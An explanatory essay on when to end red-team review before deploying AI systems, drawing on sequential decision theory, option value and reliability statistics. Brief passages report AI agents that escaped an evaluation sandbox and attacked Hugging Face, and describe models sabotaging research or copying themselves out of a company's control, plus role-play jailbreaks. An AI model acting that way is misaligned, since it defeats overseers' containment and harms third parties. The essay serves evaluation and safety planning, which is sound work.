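# Stopping Rules for Adversarial Review Before Irreversible AI Deployment

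## What does it mean to finish an adversarial review?

An adversarial review is an organised effort, by people or AI systems, to find flaws in a plan or system before someone makes a decision on it. A red team carries out such a review by attacking the plan or system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American simulations during the Cold War kept the colours and gave red to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified computer systems, and AI developers later took up the practice. The glossary of the US standards agency, NIST, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment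 and together with the developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises this testing as too narrow, because the older exercise also questioned the plan itself before anyone had built anything.

Reviewers work in rounds, each a unit of effort such as a week of attacks by one team. People can use a general-purpose model in endlessly many ways, so a red team can never try everything and could always run another round. The organisation therefore needs a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding when to end the review based on what it has found so far. The organisation may set this rule in advance or decide during the review.

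Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, describes an invented case. A social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and sets up a red team to test whether it will produce material about eating disorders. Specialists in AI and in eating disorders agree on what counts as such material and invent personas, such as a child who comes across it by accident. The team writes prompts by hand, uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and feeds these to the chatbot over five days. Software then counts the harmful answers. The chatbot fails more often with images than with text, and is especially weak against role play, where the attacker asks it to answer as a character. Management orders new filters and holds the launch until they are in place. Ofcom estimates that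 the exercise would take 143 person-days, including 55 for the attacks themselves.

The attacks in this story stop after five days because the plan allotted five days. The launch waits because of what the attacks found.

### Stopping, approving and sending back

Stopping an adversarial review means judging that another round is not worth doing. Organisations often confuse this judgement about the search with the decision to approve or reject, which is a judgement about the system. Approving a system means judging that it is fit for release with its residual risk, which is the probability of, or expected harm from, flaws still present when the review ends. Rejecting a system, or sending it back for repair, means judging that it is unfit as it stands.

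Stopping the search for flaws is separate from approving a release. A red team that finds a disastrous flaw on its first morning can stop, and nobody would take that as approval. A team can also run out of money before anyone has decided whether to release. And a company can approve a product but keep searching, as software firms do when they pay outside hackers to find flaws in programs already on sale.

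People often mistake the end of a search for a finding that the system is safe. *CART* (2026) presents an automated red-teaming system in which each test helps to choose the next, and warns that its results describe what the tests found and do not estimate how often a model fails in real use. Such results can justify ending a search that has become unproductive, but approving deployment also requires an assessment of what the search missed.

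An organisation can approve a project without resolving every risk found in review. Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as having begun as part of project approval, and they hold that an organisation should know about the risks its red team identifies but need not deal with all of them. Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of cancelling a release or limiting it to a small number of trusted users. Both happened within three days in September 2026. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a model after internal tests, and its *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google kept its most powerful model from the general public.

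A decision-maker can err by releasing a system with a serious flaw or by delaying a sound one. Reviewers tend to think about the first error, while the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* examines the harm from delay. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps developing and using its models internally, the gap widens between what insiders and the public have. The author worries that this gap makes it more likely that a misaligned AI or a small group of people takes power, and tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. A rule strict enough to prevent every flawed release would block all releases, so any usable rule accepts some chance of both errors.

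The quality of a review is separate from whether the system has errors. A careless review may well precede the release of a sound model, so a launch without problems is weak evidence that the reviewers looked for long enough.

### Five kinds of stopping rule

The simplest rule is to end the review when the time, the money or the allotted number of tests runs out. This rule measures effort. Ofcom collected figures on the scale of real exercises. OpenAI had 50 outside experts test its model GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, over six months. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers and took eight months to gather nearly 40,000 attack prompts. Google's exercises typically last between one and a half and three months. Automated reviews have budgets too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search limited to a fixed number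 of queries to the model. An outsider can use such figures to compare the effort put into different reviews, but not to estimate how much remained to be found.

A second kind of rule ends the review at saturation, when further effort by the same method against the same system finds almost nothing new. It uses the discovery rate, which is the number of new distinct flaws found per unit of effort. The learning-based system just mentioned, for example, counts unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. Red teams often report a different figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of all attempts that produce the harm. If 200 out of 1,000 prompts succeed and all 200 rely on the same role-play trick, the attack success rate is 20 per cent, but the team has found only one flaw. If the next thousand prompts succeed just as often by the same trick, the discovery rate has dropped to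 zero, but the model is as easy to break as before.

With a statistical threshold, the organisation sets a failure rate and ends the review once the evidence shows, with a stated degree of confidence, whether the system is above or below it. Ofcom recommends a simple version, an attack success rate above which evaluators would call a model unsafe. The rule measures how often the system fails on a defined population of tests, so the usefulness of the result depends on which population is chosen. *CART*'s search starts broadly and then follows weaknesses as they appear. This works well for finding failures but poorly for estimating their frequency, because the tests concentrate on the model's weak points more than ordinary users do.

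Some reviews end when no objection remains unanswered. This rule depends on the state of an argument, so it suits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case, and the review continues until the developer has dealt with every defeater the critics raise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Ideally the documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. A review that ends when every objection has been answered can still miss objections that nobody thought of.

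Finally, a review may end when a responsible person signs to accept the residual risk. The signature shows that this person is willing to answer for the outcome, but it may rest on all the other kinds of evidence or on very little. Signing is an act of approval, and it works as a stopping rule because the search for problems tends to lose its staff and purpose once someone has signed.

An organisation may combine several of these. For example, a team might have eight weeks to meet a threshold and also need a director's sign-off. It then matters which requirement the organisation drops when they conflict. If it launches after eight weeks without meeting the threshold, the deadline was the real stopping rule.

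### Degrees of irreversibility

The harm from a wrong approval depends partly on how much of the approval the organisation can reverse. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost, and ways of releasing an AI system differ a good deal in how reversible they are.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it or repair it for all users at once. Withdrawal prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done with the model's help. Deploying even a hosted model is therefore only partly reversible, and a flaw that allows one very serious misuse could cause harm before anyone switches the model off.

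A developer cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and companies that have built products on the model inherit its flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern for this reason, and because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Reviewers of a hosted model can test it with its safeguards on, but before a release of weights they also have to ask what the model will do after an attacker has retrained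 it. Bengio and colleagues call for additional testing to cover this.

Lasting effects can also begin well before any public release. Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, employees could misuse a model, or a model with goals of its own could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control.

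*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) goes further and treats training as much less reversible than either internal use or public access. If a company ends public access, it also ends the risk of further misuse through that access. Once it has trained a model, however, a thief could take the weights even if the company never trains the model any further. The company could delete the weights, but it would lose a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so whether training counts as irreversible depends on what cost the company considers acceptable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

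Adversarial review can itself affect systems outside the developer's own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation at the time. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk, and they got around the controls that should have isolated them. Another round of testing would have revealed more about those models while also increasing exposure to them.

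"Before release" is therefore too coarse a description of when a review must finish. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each, and an organisation can ask before each stage whether its critics have looked enough. Staged release applies the same idea to public release. The developer releases the system in steps, for example to progressively larger groups, and can halt or reverse each step before taking the next. This gives reviewers evidence from real use while mistakes are still fairly easy to correct. If the last step is to publish the model's weights, that step is as final as it would have been without the earlier ones.

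### When the system changes under review

In practice, developers fix the problems a red team finds, so the repaired system is no longer the one the team tested. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that a fix introduces no new problems. Ofcom advises a new assessment after every major change because each adjustment alters the likelihood of harmful output. In Ofcom's own hypothetical example, however, the service installs its filters and launches without a second assessment.

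We also can't assume that the repair worked. Ofcom cites a 2023 study in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots from OpenAI and Google five months after an earlier exercise. Both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in the meantime, but the chatbots produced false narratives to the same degree as before.

A successful repair can also leave open the question of when to stop. *ARES* (2026) describes a method that attacks a language model together with the reward model that scores its answers, and then repairs the weaknesses it finds. The first round exposed vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5 per cent, and a second round, after the repair, exposed them at a rate of 4.3 per cent. The paper takes this as proof that the repair was comprehensive. The gain against this kind of attack is large, but the remaining failures were different in kind, often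 involving more complex reasoning or ambiguous requests, and a low rate in one project's follow-up test does not show how the model would fare against critics with other methods. The paper also argues that removing the last few per cent would typically make a model refuse too many harmless requests. If so, a rule requiring zero failures would send the system back for repair repeatedly, and each repair might make it less useful.

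How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the repair. A filter that blocks certain prompts leaves the underlying model unchanged, so most of what the team learned about the model still holds, although the filter can make its own mistakes. One developer told Ofcom about classifiers that had flagged pictures of belly buttons as sexual content. Retraining changes the model itself and may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. An earlier clean result, meaning a test or round that found no flaw of the kind sought, then applies to the new version only to the extent that there is reason to think the relevant behaviour stayed the same.

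This difficulty affects each of the five rules differently. Under a deadline, each day spent on repairs leaves one less day to test the repaired model. A discovery rate that had levelled off may rise again, and a statistical sample drawn from the old version no longer describes the new one. Answers to old objections may rest on facts that have changed. A director who signed before the last round of retraining has accepted the risks of a model that the company will not release.

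## When is another round of review worth its cost?

Another round of review is worth running if the harm it would prevent, on average, outweighs its downsides, including the reviewers' time and whatever people lose while the release waits. A round can prevent harm only by changing what the organisation does next. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. Another round would have no such value if managers would release the system whatever the reviewers found.

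The theory grew out of weapons testing. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example, and a navy captain objected that a seasoned officer could often see which design was better long before the end. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who were advising the government on statistics, could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, whose solution became sequential analysis. In Wald's scheme, the tester decides after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or observe again. His test stops at limits that depend on the error rates the tester will tolerate. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) instead assigns costs to errors and observations. At each stage, the decision-maker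 either stops and acts or gathers more information at a known cost.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the chance, on present evidence, that a system has a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed system loses L, rejecting a sound one loses its benefit B, and a round of review costs c. The average loss is therefore p × L from releasing now and (1 − p) × B from rejecting now. For another round, it is c plus the average loss from the best choice afterwards. That later loss depends on the same comparison one round later, so reviewers calculate backwards from the last possible round, after which they can only release or reject.

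The organisation should release the system when p is low, reject it when p is high, and continue reviewing in between. Suppose that L is 100, B is 50 and c is 1, and that a round finds the flaw half the time if there is one. The organisation should then release when p is below 2 per cent and reject when it is above about 95 per cent. The upper threshold is so high because a round costs only 1 unit, while a sound system would bring 50. If a round costs 10, the organisation should continue only when p is between 20 and 43 per cent. If a round costs more than about 17, no value of p justifies another one, and the organisation should decide at once.

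Parmigiani (2012) points out in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that the reason for stopping does not affect the best final decision. Four clean rounds leave the same chance of a flaw whether the team planned four or ran out of money after four. This holds only if the results behind the decision to stop are on the record. If a team ran ten rounds and reported only the four clean ones, the calculated chance of a flaw would be worthless.

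The theory also assumes a single decision-maker who bears every cost. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses Wald's solution for that case as the benchmark for judging arrangements where one party gathers the evidence and another decides whether to approve.

### Four clean rounds, or eleven

The calculation is simplest when the organisation will release the system unless the review finds something. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has one serious flaw. A round of review costs 1 unit and has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Finding it saves 100 units because the organisation can repair it before release. If p is the probability that the flaw exists before a given round, that round saves p × ½ × 100 units on average, which exceeds its cost when p is above 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the average saving is 10 units, so the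 round is worth its cost.

| Clean rounds so far | Chance of a flaw | Average saving from the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.8 |

The fourth round is the last one worth its cost. The four-round plan costs 3.6 units on average, because it ends early if a round finds a problem, and it saves 18.75. If all four rounds find nothing, the organisation still has a 1.5 per cent chance of losing 100 units.

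If finding the flaw saves 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent. The chance that a flaw remains is 0.024 per cent after ten clean rounds and 0.012 per cent after eleven, so review stops after eleven. Raising the stakes a hundredfold therefore makes the review less than three times as long.

The reason is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance of a flaw divided by the chance that there is none. These start at 1 to 4. A sound system always gives a clean round and a flawed one does so half the time, so every clean round halves the odds, to 1 to 8, then 1 to 16. Doubling the saving halves the threshold, and one more clean round is enough to get below it. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings and adds about that many rounds. More generally, if a round finds the flaw with probability q and finding it saves S, the number of clean rounds needed is roughly

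log(starting odds × qS/c) ÷ log(1/(1 − q)),

rounded up. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Even a potential disaster does not justify endless review by the same method, so long as each round really does halve the odds.

With a weaker method, the same rule can end a review while the chance of a flaw is still uncomfortably high. If each round has a one in ten chance of finding the flaw when it exists, the threshold for a saving of 100 is 10 per cent. Reviewers should then stop after eight clean rounds, when the chance of a flaw is still 9.7 per cent. Another round with the same method would not be worth the money, but a round with a better method might be.

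### Looking one round ahead

The table compares each round's value with its own cost and ignores any rounds that might follow. This shortcut gives the right answer here because every clean round makes the next one less valuable. Once a round is not worth running, no later round will be either, so continuing cannot make up the loss. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls such problems monotone and shows that looking one stage ahead is optimal for them if the number of rounds is limited, or if it is unlimited and some further conditions hold.

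The shortcut fails when early rounds prepare for later ones. Suppose a red team spends its first round building tools and finds nothing, then finds the flaw half the time in the second. A team that looked only one round ahead would never begin, because the first round costs 1 and saves nothing, even though the two rounds together cost 2 and save 10. Reviewers here have to look at least two rounds ahead. The chapter also covers rules that look any fixed number of stages ahead.

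The example allows for only one flaw, but a real system may have many. If flaws arise independently at a known average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and reviewers can't infer how many are left from how many they have found. The best plan is then to set the number of rounds in advance. Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky used such a model in 1982 to decide how many times to proofread a document, assuming that a reader is equally likely to notice every misprint. A reply, *Hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that the model's conclusions can mislead badly if some misprints are harder to notice than others. It suggested counting each type of error separately, and said the warning applies perhaps even more to debugging programs.

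Suppose the flaw in the example is equally likely to be easy to find, with a 90 per cent chance of detection per round, or hard to find, with a 10 per cent chance. The first round still has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. But clean rounds soon rule out an easy flaw and do little to rule out a hard one. After four clean rounds, the chance of a flaw is 7.6 per cent, five times the figure in the table. The error is far larger with 10,000 units at stake. A team that assumed constant detection would stop after eleven clean rounds, believing the chance of a flaw was 0.012 per cent when it was really 3.8 per cent. The correct calculation gives a stopping point of 46 rounds.

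Independence between rounds matters for the same reason. If the same people repeat the same attacks, the second round adds little to the first. If later rounds miss everything the first round missed, the chance that a flaw remains stays at 11.1 per cent however many clean rounds follow. And if the method cannot find a certain class of flaw however long reviewers work, even the first clean round does not change the chance that such a flaw is present.

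The logarithmic result is mathematically sound, but it rests on an assumption that reviewers can seldom check. When the stakes are very high, the number of rounds worth running depends more on the kind of flaw that is hardest to find than on the average flaw.

### When release cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify holding back a project. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can permanently develop now or later. An owner who decides now commits to the use that is better on average, while one who waits can learn what each use is worth and then pick the better one. The option value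 of waiting is the difference, E[max] − max[E], which is the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes. It is never negative, and it exists even for an owner who does not mind risk.

Using the earlier figures, publishing a model's weights now, with a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20 units. This is positive, so publishing would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the flaw exists, the developer could publish only a sound model, and the expected value before the cost of waiting would be 0.8 × 50, or 40 units. The option value is the difference, 20 units, and waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than that. One round of review that finds the flaw half the time raises the expected value from 20 to 30. This gain of 10 is already in the first row of the table, so an organisation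 that has counted the value of a round's findings should not add option value on top.

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, publication would still be worth 20 units afterwards, minus any loss from the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, argues in the case of forests that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify another month before release unless someone can say what the developer would learn in that month.

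Few studies have measured the size of option value. The OECD describes one of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The theory is simplest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish weights. When the choice is how much to commit, uncertainty does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

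A release that the developer can reverse needs less review beforehand. Suppose the developer can withdraw a hosted model as soon as the flaw appears, losing 10 units instead of 100. Releasing now is then worth 38 units, knowing for certain whether the flaw exists would add only 2, and the first round of review only breaks even.

Staged release uses this difference. Suppose a month of limited hosting teaches as much as a closed round and costs half as much, because some users already benefit, but does 10 units of harm if the flaw exists. While the chance of a flaw is above 5 per cent, a closed round has the lower expected cost, so the developer runs three. After that, limited hosting has the lower expected cost, and it remains worthwhile until the chance falls below 1.25 per cent, which takes two months without finding a flaw. The developer then publishes the weights with a 0.8 per cent chance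 of a flaw instead of 1.5 per cent. The gain depends on the early users resembling the later ones. A trial among trusted customers may reveal little about what hostile strangers will do, and a single grave misuse could cause the full loss during the trial.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may bring a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, much as a clean round does. They set the initial chance at 20 per cent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. On these figures, the odds that one is coming halve after about 14 years without a disaster.

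A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the risk of being unable to go back, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. In the paper's numerical example, half the sectors cannot switch back, and a disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 per cent.

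In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when future output grows quickly, a short delay takes away little of its total value. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefit. They also assume that learning comes with time and does not depend on how many sectors have adopted, so gradual adoption limits the damage but adds no information. They leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Adoption takes decades in their example because learning comes from waiting, and an adversarial review is an attempt to learn faster.

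### What delay costs

Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action may avoid unnecessary spending, but warming continues in the meantime. A delayed AI system might have helped patients or prevented accidents, and those losses count against each round of review.

In the four-round example, if delay raises the cost of a round from 1 unit to 5, the threshold for another round rises to 10 per cent and review ends after two clean rounds. If the cost stays at 1 but there is a 60 per cent chance that a competitor will release a system that does the same harm anyway, finding the flaw saves only 40 units on average, and review ends after three clean rounds. The two changes together raise the threshold to 25 per cent, above the 20 per cent starting chance of a flaw, so not even one round is worth running.

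With 10,000 units at stake, the same two changes shorten the review only from eleven rounds to seven. Delay and competition are good reasons to end a search for moderate flaws early, but much weaker reasons when the flaw could be catastrophic. The argument about rivals also holds only if the competitor's system would cause the same harm, which is a stronger claim than saying the competitor will release something.

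In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats delay as very harmful. He considers when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if it might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that success would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years today. On that assumption, launching immediately would increase average life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

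These figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Take a starting risk of 20 per cent. If safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting is not worthwhile. At 10 per cent a year the best delay is about eight months, at 50 per cent it is 2.6 years, and at 90 per cent it falls back to 1.3 years, because the work is soon done. The logarithm appears here as well: at 50 per cent a year, a starting risk of 80 per cent instead of 20 adds just two years.

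Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and to slow down later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds tests that a risky system is more likely to fail, the best launch date depends on the results, with the developer launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it doesn't. The imagined tests can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they still improve the outcome, provided that decision-makers let the results affect the launch.

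The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only people who are already alive. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that this is the correct stance. If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of those now living. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. In this model, waiting makes sense until another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by less than those other dangers add in a year. Binder was surprised to find that launching at a risk of a few per cent could still be rational, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and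 calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper does favour speed in the early stages, but it places its pause at the point where an adversarial review of the finished system would take place.

How long such a pause can last depends partly on competitors. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its own lead to pause, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which leaves time for only a few rounds of review. He thinks the rival might agree to pause too if those rounds produce clear evidence of danger, in which case the leader would lose less of its lead during the next round.

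## How much does finding nothing prove?

The last section's calculations assumed detection rates that reviewers can seldom check. After a review that finds nothing, reviewers do know how many attempts they made without producing the harm they were looking for.

The rule of three is the simplest way to interpret such a result. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can only rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent.

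If each trial produces the event with probability p, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, more than 95 per cent of series of n trials would therefore include at least one event.

If an AI system gives no harmful answers to 300 test prompts, its rate of harmful answers is probably below about 1 per cent. A service that handles a million similar prompts a day could still give 10,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 prompts with no harmful answers. This requirement is much less favourable than the last section's logarithmic rule, which assumed a flaw that shows up in half of all rounds. A harm that appears once in 10,000 prompts can go undetected through thousands of them.

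The bound is also weaker for subsets of the data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too, such as age groups. If only 30 of the 300 prompts were in Welsh, the developer can rule out only harm rates above about 10 per cent for Welsh prompts.

A 95 per cent upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a developer could replace a model whose known harm rate is 0.5 per cent with one that has passed all 300 test prompts. If the developer treats the upper bound of 1 per cent as the new model's rate, it will keep the old model. But if every rate was equally likely before testing, the best estimate of the new model's rate is 0.33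 per cent, and there is a 78 per cent chance that the new model is safer. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, halves that estimate to 0.17 per cent. Because the estimate after a clean result depends heavily on what the reviewers believed beforehand, the paper recommends including real background knowledge in the calculation and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

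### Surviving as long again

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power stations met this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a while without failing and asked how long it is likely to continue. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the observer starts out completely ignorant of what that rate is. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

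t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of lasting another 1,000. It has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000.

Some systems need to be far more reliable than testing can show. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years of flying. But an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the software's reliability must watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds that it will run for another billion without failing.

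An observer who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software should have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and there is time to test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe that the software meets this requirement before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other grounds for such a belief, including the developer's record, mathematical proofs and the use of several independently written versions. Each helped somewhat, but even together they fell well short of justifying it.

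Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether to trust the test equipment and the program that judges the results. AI developers have the same difficulty when they use one model to score another's answers. If the scoring model overlooks a certain kind of harm, a million clean scores are no more reassuring about that harm than a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common view that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

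### Testing again after a repair

Reviews rarely finish without finding a fault, and after each repair someone has to decide how much failure-free testing the system now needs. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* because of a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Handling about 4,600 realistic simulated demands without failure would be enough. A single failure would end the test, since the regulator would not accept software with a known fault.

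One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and make it pass the same test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the successes before the failure. A failure on the third demand suggests poor workmanship, and repeating the same test doesn't account for that. A team that may repeat the test as often as it likes will also pass eventually, even if it never repairs anything.

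Their first alternative counts every demand since testing began. Testing must total 4,602 demands if none has failed, 6,635 if one has and 8,402 if two have. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failure, which is more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, another 2,033 are enough.

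Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter alternative, which requires a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The first test also takes 4,602 clean demands, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two. Even if the first test fails on its last demand, the next test is now slightly longer, at 4,627 demands. They think this requirement better reflects what a regulator wants to know, which is how the software will behave in service. Being 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, and doesn't show how much higher.

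Neither rule assumes that the repair reduced the risk, because the removed fault may have contributed very little to the total. The rules also don't account for a repair that makes things worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad fix could do unlimited damage to reliability, but they do not try to model it. Since retraining an AI model can have such side effects, their figures are best read as a minimum for a retrained model.

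The reactor testers ran the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time, because it was convenient. The point at which a failure appeared therefore depended on the order of the batches, so the testers could not stop at the first failure and had to complete the whole set before consulting the totals. A red team that works through one category of harm after another is in the same position.

### What a clean safety test can show

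Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to tests that put a fixed set of adversarial prompts to an AI model. Kaur compares two hypotheses. On the first, the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers at a rate p. On the second, it is acceptable and does so at half that rate, since a 50 per cent reduction is what safety reports most often claim. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ if the model is unsafe and (1 − p/2)ⁿ if it is acceptable. The ratio between them,

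Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 per cent, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.07, so a reviewer who began with even odds now sees a 7 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If p is 0.1 per cent, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, because an unsafe model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would probably have passed too.

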